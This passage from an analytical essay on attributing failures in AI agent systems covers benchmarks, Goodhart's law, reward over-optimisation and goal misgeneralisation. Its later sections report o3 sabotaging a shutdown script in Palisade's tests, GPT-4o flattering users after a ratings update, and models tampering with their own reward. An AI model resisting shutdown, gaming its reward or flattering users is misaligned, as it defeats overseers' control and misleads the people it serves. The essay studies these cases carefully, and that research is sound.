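This is closer to the definition than asking experts for the worst mistake, but it has problems. The model that writes the corrections has access to the answer, so its correction to an early step could include a hint that makes the run succeed even if the original step hadn't caused the failure. The published algorithm also tries each correction only once and stops at the first success. Suppose the true decisive step is the tenth, and any rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, whatever the correction. There is then a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) that a replay of one of the first nine steps succeeds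 by luck and the algorithm labels that step as decisive. Repeating each replay and comparing it with reruns of the original action, as Canale and Soulis do, would catch many of these errors.

The dataset excludes failures with no decisive step. If no single correction works, the algorithm reaches the end of the log and records nothing. Injected failures each have one known fault by design. The training data therefore contain only failures that a single correction can prevent, but the trained model must output one step for every failure it is later given.

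On Who&When, this training brought AgenTracer-8B, a small model, roughly up to the level of Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger one. Without the correct answer in the prompt, AgenTracer-8B found the labelled step in 20.7% of the Magentic-One logs and 37.3% of the others, compared with 3.5% and 5.6% before the training. Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 19.0% and 38.8%.

### When the experts disagree

Who&When has one right answer per log, but *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single right answer. In its example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks starting with code is acceptable. They blame different steps because they disagree about how the agents should have done the job.

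Their benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 logs from 121 agent configurations. The researchers hired three experts after interviews and trial annotations. Each expert independently reviewed every step of every log, marked the failures, and wrote a reason and a better action for each. This took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. The researchers report that experts differed on the failure-inducing step in up to about 60% of cases.

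MP-Bench keeps the disagreement among its three experts and ranks steps by how many of them marked each one, from three votes down to one. A developer can start with the failures that all three recognised and leave the debatable ones for later.

The researchers ran each language model three times on each log, ranked its answers by the same kind of vote, and compared the two rankings. Their measure gives the most weight to the top places and equals 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built team's logs, compared with 0.13 for random ranking, and 0.79 on the automatically assembled teams' logs, compared with 0.31. Combining one answer from each of three models worked better than combining three answers from any one of them.

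From this, In and colleagues conclude that earlier scores were poor largely because answers were graded as if only one step could be right, not because the models lacked ability. They are probably right that exact matching is harsh. On Who&When, a model that names a step the experts nearly chose scores zero, the same as one that names a harmless step.

But the comparison changes several things at once. MP-Bench uses newer models, combines three runs, gives credit for partial agreement and sets a different task. Under its guide, the experts had to mark every incorrect action, including repeats, while the task in Who&When is to find the one that decided the outcome. A model could be good at listing mistakes and still bad at telling which one mattered. The weak results of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When suggest that newer models explain little of the gap, which leaves the scoring and the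 task as possible explanations. Testing the same models on the same logs with both tasks and both scoring methods would help to separate them.

Experts can also disagree because one of them missed something, and the counts alone don't reveal which disagreements are of that kind. Suppose a set of logs contains 137 real errors, and the three experts would agree on all of them if someone pointed them out. Twelve are so obvious that everybody marks them. Each expert notices each of the other 125 with a probability of one third, independently. On average the experts will mark 100 different steps. All three will mark about 17 of these, exactly two will mark 28, and just one will mark 56. Those are almost exactly the MP-Bench percentages, yet nobody in the example has a different perspective from anybody else. (They all miss another 37 errors.)

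A good fit is easy to get with two adjustable numbers, so the example is not evidence that the real experts were careless. But they averaged slightly under a minute per step on the hand-built team's logs, including the time spent writing, so they likely overlooked some things. Showing each expert the others' marks and reasons could help separate oversights from real differences of view. Experts should correct an oversight once someone points it out, so the disagreements that remain should mostly be real.

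### Following an error through the log

Agents repeat one another, so one false statement can appear at many steps. Several methods from 2026 draw a graph with an arrow from each step to the later steps that relied on it, then look for where the error entered. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) works back from the step where the failure becomes visible, and also looks for loops in which an error persists. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) discards errors that the agents later corrected, so that the failure isn't attributed to a harmless early error.

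Wang and colleagues' method, DCFA, has a language model draw the graph, suggest a step and then examine its neighbours. In one of their cases, a team of agents had to find the character missing from a program. The correct answer was a backtick, but the team gave "k". At step 8 a web agent returned incomplete definitions, at step 9 the coordinator passed them on unchecked, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution. DCFA chose step 12 because correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not made the run succeed. However, a language model predicted the effect of each correction and nobody reran the task, so the choice of step 12 is a hypothesis to test.

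DCFA draws an arrow only if the model judges the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one. Applied strictly, this rule excludes the two stale refund pages, since neither was necessary for the decision at step 4. It also excludes joint causes, since none is sufficient alone. The graph could therefore miss the combinations of causes that make attribution hard.

Other methods use much smaller models. In *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, Li, Bei and colleagues (2026) train a small network called AFANet on graphs that link neighbouring turns and turns by the same agent. *ASCon* (2026) uses one graph of steps and another of agents. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the wording of log entries without using a graph, and they test their method against ASCon.

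| Method | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DCFA, average over six language models | The exact labelled step | Who&When: 44.8% for automatically assembled teams, 20.7% for Magentic-One |
| AFANet | The faulty agents, or the faulty agents with their error types | Who&When: 37.9 out of 100 for agents, 6.9 with error types |
| ASCon | The exact labelled step | 77.1% on injected faults, 18.8% on natural failures |
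| RecordRoute | The exact labelled step | 88.5% on injected faults, 27.1% on natural failures |

These scores aren't directly comparable. AFANet doesn't identify steps, and its scores penalise both missing a responsible agent and wrongly flagging another. It was also trained on a different benchmark, where it scored 74.2 for identifying agents.

The drop from injected faults to natural failures is more informative, because Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same two methods on both. Other differences may also contribute to the drop, since the logs with injected faults averaged about six entries and the natural ones 27, and there were far more injected failures to learn from. Still, RecordRoute found almost nine in ten of the injected faults by looking only at words and fragments of words, so many of those faults may simply have recognisable wording. A high score on injected faults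 is therefore weak evidence that a tool will find the cause of a real incident.

### Using these tools in an investigation

Wang and colleagues say that their tool should assist human analysis, not replace it, and the scores support this. For a single incident, a tool can suggest where to start reading. Given whole Magentic-One logs, GPT-4o picked a step within five of the labelled one 43% of the time, though in a short log that range covers most of the steps.

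The tools are more dependable for finding patterns across many failures than for diagnosing a single one. All three of the original Who&When methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible, despite getting many individual logs wrong. A team could use that result to decide which agent to improve. Diagnoses can also help fix failing systems. In the AgenTracer experiments, giving the systems the model's diagnoses improved their results by 4.8% to 14.2%, although this doesn't show that each diagnosis was correct.

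To attribute one failure, an investigator can ask several models to list every step that may have caused it, rank the steps by how many models listed them, and replay the top few with a control. Some tools include the replay. *Dittany* (2026) describes an earlier method, DoVer, that tests a suspected step by changing it and running the task again. If no single correction works, the investigator should try correcting two steps together before ruling out the candidates.

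The log also limits what any of these tools can find. According to the instructions in *BLADE* (2026), the agent responsible for an error may not be the one recorded as its author. Sometimes no agent is responsible. If the shop had never filed its current policy, the search agent would have done nothing wrong by fetching the old one. If someone had switched off the checker, the log would have no step 6, so a tool that must name a step would name one of the other five.

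## How optimising a proxy fails and what evidence it leaves

An agent's log begins after its training has ended. If the refund assistant made its promise because it was trained on thumbs-up ratings, every step in the log may look normal for that model. The evidence has to come from comparing what the training rewarded with what the shop wanted.

Goodhart's law concerns how a proxy can stop matching the goal it stands for. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when policymakers try to use it "for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a broader paraphrase.

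Neither version of the law implies that performance on the real goal gets worse. If ratings used to track good service closely and now track it loosely, the law has held, but the service may still have improved. Proxy failure requires a loss on the goal, so citing the law doesn't establish that a proxy failure occurred.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

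In the regressional variant, the proxy score S is the goal G plus some noise:

S = G + noise

Choosing outputs with a high S favours those with a high G, but it also favours those whose noise happens to raise S. Suppose the shop's software drafts 50 replies to each customer and sends the one with the highest predicted rating. Some of the winners are excellent, while others are ordinary replies that the prediction overrated. On average, the winners will be worse than predicted but better than a reply picked at random. To detect this, the shop can ask people who had no part in the original ratings to score the winners. Their scores should be lower than the predictions on average but still rise with them.

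The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. One simple model has a break at some score a:

G = S + x when S is at most a, and G = S + y when S is above a

If y is much lower than x, a proxy learned only from scores below a does not indicate the drop. The forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* uses basketball to show how this extremal failure differs from selection on noise, which is the regressional kind. In the regressional example, height helps, but a random seven-foot person would probably be a worse player than the best player, who is only 6'3". The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", who needed leg braces to walk.

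Language models have a similar problem with the length of their answers. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may give high scores to answers far longer than any it learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report seeing optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The sign of an extremal failure is a plot of the goal against the proxy that rises over the familiar range and then levels off or falls.

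In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal go together, but the optimiser raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. The refund assistant could fail this way. In the conversations that customers rated, correct handling of a valid claim may have led to a refund promise, and the promise to a thumbs-up:

correct handling → refund promise → thumbs-up

Training can raise the ratings by acting on the middle of this chain, so that the assistant promises refunds whether or not the claim is valid. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two other causal structures. In one, an optimiser pushes a shared cause of the goal and the proxy to an extreme, which weakens the relationship between them. In the other, it sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.

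An investigator can test for a causal failure by changing only the suspected feature. If adding a refund promise to otherwise identical replies raises their ratings without improving the service, the ratings respond to the promise itself. The same test helps distinguish extremal from causal failure when the feature is answer length. If the failure is extremal, extra length improves answers up to a point, whereas if it is causal, padding never helped and informative answers just happened to be longer.

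In the adversarial variant, someone else manipulates the proxy for their own goals. Suppose an AI shopping agent recommends products by their star ratings, and a seller posts false reviews of a poor product. The reviews widen the gap between rating and quality where the seller profits from it. Such a gap usually appears after people learn how the measure works, is largest among those who gain from it, and shrinks when the agent switches to a measure they don't know about.

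The model being optimised can itself be the adversary if it manipulates the measure used to train it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this. Models have since tampered with their own reward in an experiment that Shah and colleagues cite.

### Several variants from one act of optimisation

These mechanisms often occur together, and training the refund assistant on ratings could set off all four. Some customers click the wrong button, so training rewards a few bad replies by accident. The assistant learns that promises earn good ratings regardless of the customer's claim. It then makes promises larger than any in the rated conversations, so large that even customers might have found them suspicious. Customers who hear about the ratings give a thumbs-up to every offer of money, hoping to make the next version more generous. Each mechanism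 widens the gap between the ratings and good service, and the size of the gap doesn't show how much each contributed.

In a post for Convergence Analysis, Mateusz explains why the variants overlap by treating them all as mistakes about a causal chain from an action to the goal and then to the measurement. Someone can be wrong about which variables affect which, about the shape of an effect, or about its random part, and can make more than one of these mistakes at once.

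*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) adds five failures that can occur when several agents optimise at once. In accidental steering, agents together push a system past a point that none would have reached alone. For example, if a relationship breaks when the total push exceeds 10, three agents that each push by 4 will break it. In one of Manheim's examples, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals waste resources by competing for them. In the other three failures, an opponent exploits weaknesses in another agent's model, feeds it false or selected data, or directly alters its reward or outputs. An investigator may need the records of every agent involved, since each agent's log can look reasonable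 by itself.

### How much selection on noise can explain

Selection on noise happens with every imperfect proxy, so it is useful to calculate its effect before looking for anything worse. Let G and the noise be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let S = G + noise. The average goal among outputs with score s is then

average G = s × Var(G) ÷ [Var(G) + Var(noise)].

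For outputs chosen at S = 4, this gives 4 × 1 ÷ 2 = 2. That is less than the 4 you would expect if you took the score as an estimate of the goal, but still much better than the average of 0 for unselected outputs.

Suppose the chosen outputs actually average −1. Selection on noise explains the fall from 4 to 2. The other 3 units, from 2 to −1, must have another cause. That could be an extremal or causal failure of the same proxy, or something unrelated to the proxy, such as an out-of-date policy.

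The answer depends on the variance of the noise and on its shape. If the variance were 3, the expected average would be 1 and only 2 units would need another cause. To see the effect of shape, suppose the noise is usually zero, but is +5 for one output in 50 and −5 for another one in 50. Its mean is still 0 and its variance still 1. But among outputs with a score of exactly 4, about 97% now have noise of +5 and therefore a G of −1. The average G is −0.87, so noise alone has produced nearly the whole fall.

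Looking at all outputs above a threshold, instead of those at one exact score, avoids this problem. If the noise is independent of G, a higher G never makes an output less likely to pass the threshold. Selection with such noise may therefore not raise average G, but it can't lower it.

Random error in a proxy can make the average goal value rise and then fall as selection on the proxy gets stricter. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. It proves that if the errors are independent of the goal and have sufficiently heavier tails than the goal does, raising the selection threshold far enough brings the average goal value back to where it started, because the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors. Independent error can therefore explain a fall back towards the starting level, but not a fall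 below it.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the models' errors were too. They also doubt that errors are independent of the goal in practice. The calculation works best as a baseline, with the noise estimated from repeated or independent ratings where possible.

### Over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation is the stage at which raising the proxy score further worsens results on the real goal. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure when it begins. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers.

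They then optimised language models against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that its answers score higher. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

The strength of optimisation was measured by KL divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. If d is the square root of that divergence, these formulas describe the gain in gold score, R:

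- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the goal improves at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of about 6 answers gives a gain of 0.75. The gain peaks at 1 with about 147 answers and falls back to 0.75 with about 22,000.

The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. KL divergence was a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence for the same gain.

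Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the initial slope mainly to regressional effects and the later decline mainly to extremal ones. Under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the proxy k times on fresh feedback during optimisation adds βd log k to the final gold score but does not reduce the part of the gap that comes from α. This suggests a way to distinguish the two effects, since fresh feedback should help much more with an extremal failure than with a regressional one.

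In the calculation above, a gap of 2 opens up between the proxy and gold scores without any exploitation of quirks in the reward model, and the goal improves. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore oversimplifies when it treats this gap as the degree to which a model exploits such quirks.

### What later studies confirm and revise

The evidence for the general pattern is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Some training methods learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of the goal. But a quadratic in d fits about equally well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey,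 describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

How much optimisation is too much depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K is well above log M, more optimisation has little left to gain and may do harm. More data help only slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about 40%.

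Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted dependence on data fitted well, although for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well as its square root. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies. Investigators still have a reason to ask how much preference data a developer had, since an amount of optimisation that suits one proxy may be excessive for another.

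A more accurate proxy is not always a better one to optimise. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. A gold model trained on Reddit votes supplied the judges' training labels and rated the results. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. Yet judges that answered immediately produced writers with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. (The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning itself may not be responsible.)

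One writing model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. In another test, a judge that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time produced a better writing model than a later version of the same judge that agreed 82.3% of the time. A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that it did no harm during training.

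In the same study, loosening the penalty for moving away from the original model raised the peak gold rating from 357 under the tightest setting to 1,122 under the loosest. So a large departure from the original model is not by itself evidence of proxy failure.

Those ratings are only as reliable as the gold model. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a writer shared the same opening line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it picked those from training with the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show which are better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their design, which can't capture any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

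### What a claim of proxy failure needs

Four pieces of evidence make a claim of proxy failure credible.

1. A named proxy. "The thumbs-up rate that the reward model predicts" is specific enough to check, while "engagement" is not. Some systems optimise several measures at once. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 added user ratings to an existing reward signal, so a claim about that update has to specify which signal it means.

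2. An independent measure of the goal. Staff at the shop could compare a random sample of promises with the correct refund policy. A second model trained on the same thumbs-up data would be a poor substitute, because it would probably share the first one's errors. Complaints would be misleading too, since customers rarely complain about being offered money.

3. Optimisation or selection on the proxy. Someone must have used the measure to train the system, to choose among its outputs or to decide which version to launch. If the shop collected ratings but never used them, they can't have made the assistant more generous. Choosing the best-rated of ten versions counts as selection, even if no training run used the ratings.

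4. A gap that responds to the strength of optimisation. The loss on the goal should change as developers train for longer, choose among more outputs or reduce the weight on the proxy.

The fourth usually takes the most work. Suppose the shop saved versions of its assistant during the thumbs-up training and tested each with the old policy in place and the check missing. These figures are invented, but the first and last rates of wrong promises match those in the earlier factorial test:

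| Thumbs-up training completed | Predicted thumbs-up rate | Wrong promises per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 22 |
| One third | 68% | 24 |
| Two thirds | 73% | 39 |
| All | 76% | 62 |

In the last third of training, the predicted rating rises by only 3 percentage points while wrong promises rise by 23 per 1,000. If wrong promises had risen only in the first third, a one-off change made at that time would be a more likely cause.

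Here performance on the goal itself gets worse, which is good evidence that the training contributed, though longer training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the ratings. A widening gap between proxy and goal would not have been enough, because selection on noise widens that gap even while performance on the goal improves.

Outsiders seldom have access to saved versions of a model. If they can get many answers from the model and a score for each, they can vary n in best-of-n and see whether performance on the goal falls as n grows. However, this tests the scoring and not the model's past training. Comparing released versions comes closer to testing the training, but releases usually differ in much more than how hard the developer optimised one proxy.

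## Telling proxy failure from other causes of the same behaviour

If wrong promises become more common as thumbs-up training continues, the training probably contributed to them. A single wrong promise is harder to attribute, because at least seven other causes could have produced the same words. These causes differ in what makes the failure grow, shrink or disappear, so an investigator can change one thing at a time and see which explanations still fit the results.

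In the table, the scorer is the person or program that judges finished outputs against the real goal rather than the proxy used in training. Each row applies when only one cause is acting.

| Cause | More optimisation | Different inputs | Clearer instructions | Different scorer | Best single test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy failure | Loss grows | Loss persists on familiar inputs | May hide the tendency | Loss remains | Compare versions optimised to different degrees on the same familiar inputs |
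| Capability failure | No change, or improvement | Worse on harder inputs | Little change | Loss remains | Tune the model briefly on the task and see if it succeeds |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Little change unless the training becomes more varied | Appears where the learned and intended goals diverge | May help | Loss remains | Score the bad behaviour with the original training reward |
| Shift in the inputs | Little change | Disappears on the old kind of input | Little change | Loss remains | Run old and new inputs through the same version |
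| Ambiguous instructions | Little change | Disappears where the instructions don't conflict | Large improvement | Scorers may disagree | State which instruction takes priority |
| Software fault | No steady pattern | May depend on platform or request length | Little change | Loss remains | Run the same model and inputs on different software |
| Random error | Little change | Scattered across inputs | Little change | Loss remains | Repeat the same input many times |
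| Faulty measure of the goal | Apparent loss may grow | Follows the measure's blind spots | Little change | Loss disappears | Have independent people rescore the same outputs |

Proxy failure and goal misgeneralisation are easy to confuse because in both a capable system skilfully does the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead used a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected repeated penalties, which is goal misgeneralisation.

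Those penalties rule out proxy failure, because the training reward gave this behaviour a low score. An investigator can test the refund promise in the same way by checking what rating the shop's reward model predicts for it. A high rating fits proxy failure, while a low one suggests that the assistant learned something other than what the ratings favoured. The test is most reliable when the reward is a fixed rule. A learned reward model can be inaccurate on unfamiliar replies, so its score may not match the rating customers would have given.

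Another test keeps the reward the same and varies the training situations. In one of the paper's simulated worlds, an agent could collect apples, which earned a reward, or shields, which only protected it from monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training in 100-step episodes fixed this with the same reward. The shop could retrain its assistant on ratings from many more customers with invalid claims. If those customers give false promises a thumbs-down, the assistant should make fewer of them. If they give false promises a thumbs-up, the ratings are the problem.

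Performance can also worsen with training for reasons other than a proxy. In another of these worlds, trees grew back more slowly when few were left, and an agent earned a reward for each tree it chopped. Its reward rose as it got better at chopping, then fell to near zero and stayed there for a long time because it had felled almost every tree. This resembles an over-optimisation curve, except that the reward itself fell. In a proxy failure, the proxy score should hold up or keep rising while the goal suffers, so an investigator needs curves for both the proxy score and the goal.

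Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with teaching it from scratch. If a few worked examples are enough to make the refund assistant count days correctly, it already had the ability, and something else kept it from counting correctly before.

### Where the tests run out

Several goals can fit the same behaviour. The agent that ran past the coin is the textbook case of a wrong goal, but published accounts differ on what that goal was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the agent went to the coin's original location, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it learned to go to the end of the level. Both descriptions fit because the coin was usually at the end of the level. Telling them apart would require a level where the two places differ, and even then a third goal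 might fit the result.

More data of the same kind doesn't help when it fits two rules equally well. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6", in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values. When they then gave it "6 + 2", it asked, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever you don't know" and "always ask something first", and a thousand more with two unknowns would have too.

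Sometimes the label depends on what an investigator takes the specification to be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses reward tampering, where a system takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. Whenever training rewards a system, the system has done what people asked and a computer has stored a high number, so both "do what people ask" and "get the high number stored" fit its whole history. The paper classes tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation because the developers wanted the first goal. It also argues that tampering is the correct generalisation for a system that really maximises reward.

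The two failures can also occur together, although Shah and colleagues note in their 2025 paper for Google DeepMind that either is enough to produce a misaligned agent. They cite an experiment on flattery and reward tampering. The flawed specification explains the flattery, but the tampering also required the models to extend what they had learned to a new situation. Shah and colleagues warn that their broader risk areas, such as misuse and misalignment, also overlap, and they recommend applying the remedies for each part of a mixed case. That is sensible for prevention, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

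The real goal also has to be measured, and errors in that measure can look like proxy failure. Suppose thumbs-up training leaves the true rate of wrong promises at 22 per 1,000 conversations but makes the assistant's replies warmer. Reviewers catch every wrong promise, but they also mistake 4% of the harmless warm replies for promises. They will report 22 + 0.04 × 978, or about 61 per 1,000, close to the 62 that the shop found after full training. The apparent loss also grows as training continues. Rereading the marked replies against the policy would reveal the mistake, provided that the second readers don't share the first readers' habits.

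Extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes a proxy beyond its familiar range, overlaps with input shift. When a language model starts writing answers longer than any its reward model learned from, the reward model's inputs have shifted. From the developer's point of view, a proxy is also failing under optimisation pressure. These describe the same mechanism, so an investigator should count them as one cause.

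The right repair depends on what changed the inputs. If the shop starts selling abroad and its foreign customers ask unfamiliar questions, less optimisation won't restore the old questions. If training made the replies unfamiliar, less optimisation may bring back the familiar ones. Optimisation can also change the inputs indirectly, as when a generous assistant attracts customers who want refunds. Testing each version on the same stored questions leaves this effect out of the comparison, even though the effect is part of the harm.

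### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives dates and a likely mechanism but no measured rate of sycophancy. The company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, so that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

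The return to more balanced answers suggests that the update caused the flattery, and makes a change in users an unlikely explanation. The effect of the prompt change is harder to interpret. Even if the new prompt made the model much less flattering, the old one may not have caused the flattery, because an instruction can suppress a tendency that came from training.

OpenAI suspects that the update's changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data as well as user feedback, together weakened its primary reward signal. An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone altering that signal. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.10 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.30 higher. If the new signals together have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the honest reply's lead is

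0.10 × (1 − w) − 0.30 × w = 0.10 − 0.40w.

Adding either new signal alone at a weight of 0.15 leaves the honest reply 0.04 ahead of the flattering one. Adding both brings their combined weight, w, to 0.30 and puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.02. Removing either new signal or giving the primary signal more weight would repair the combined model.

Proxy failure is still the best-supported explanation for GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI named the proxy, used it in training, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But it had no deployment test for sycophancy, and so no independent measure of that part of the goal at launch. OpenAI has also reported no comparison of versions trained with different weights on the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal and how much from the other changes.

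### Models that resist shutdown

The second case began with tests by Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. Partway through a series of maths problems, a model learned that asking for the next one would run a script that shut it down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model was scored as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the script, sometimes even after a warning that it should allow the shutdown. Other models did this less, and the paper suggests that most of the results for twelve of them could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

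One explanation is that the models have acquired a drive to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 reply by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tests a simpler explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked the model to finish the maths and told it to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without saying which mattered more. The researchers built a similar environment, varied the instructions, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition.

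| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over other instructions | 100% |
| Same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is complete | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, and they complied fully when the shutdown came after the task.

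That last condition is the most informative. A general drive to survive should still operate once the maths is done, whereas a drive to finish the task would no longer give the model a reason to resist. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete the task, and say they never claimed an overall survival motive.

Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including saving work first, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that 93% of runs ended in sabotage. The clarified prompt also made two changes. It set the priority, and it told the model to keep asking for problems, because the model had sometimes accepted the shutdown by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. The second change may explain part of the rise from 84% to 100%.

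No failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 0.6% for 500 runs. The researchers accept that more runs or a different environment might bring resistance back. Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it, and when Google DeepMind tried them, they were less effective than its own. The models may also have treated the scenario as a possible test. The question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge came up in 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs without a warning, and in 89% of those with one.

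A commenter on the post argues that "ambiguity" is the wrong diagnosis. The commenter thinks the model worked out that being shut down would stop it from finishing, which is the reasoning safety researchers worry about, and that a clear instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. One of the researchers replies that instruction-following and concern for the specific task explain all the results, so the experiment adds no evidence of a more general tendency.

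These positions conflict less than they seem to, because unclear priorities and a strong push to finish can be joint causes. Changing the instructions shows that the ambiguity was necessary for most of the resistance. It doesn't show that the ambiguity was sufficient, since a model with a weaker push to finish might have complied with the original wording. Developers may have created that push by rewarding finished tasks too heavily, which would make the resistance partly a proxy failure. Testing this would require comparing versions of one model trained with different amounts of that reward, but Google DeepMind varied only the instructions and the environment.

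### Systematic and random errors

Repeating the same input separates errors that a model makes every time from errors that come and go. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn this into a measurement:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Suppose two refund assistants each give wrong answers 10% of the time. The first always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong and the rest right, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 10% chance of being wrong on each question. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, its error is 0.10, its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9.

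When results are simply right or wrong, the measure equals the chance that a failure picked at random would disappear if someone ran the same input again. The paper scores coding tasks this way, with each automatic test passed or failed. For multiple-choice questions, it mainly uses a related measure based on the probabilities of the answers.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were less consistent on questions that took the models longer. Because those questions tend to be harder, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were less consistent in the longer half, although accuracy was similar. They call this link between length and inconsistency their most robust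 finding. The effect of model size varied with difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged but did not change the bias. An investigator can use this as a quick check, because an error that remains after averaging is systematic. A systematic error may still have a cause other than a proxy. For example, an assistant that reads an outdated policy will make the same mistake every time.

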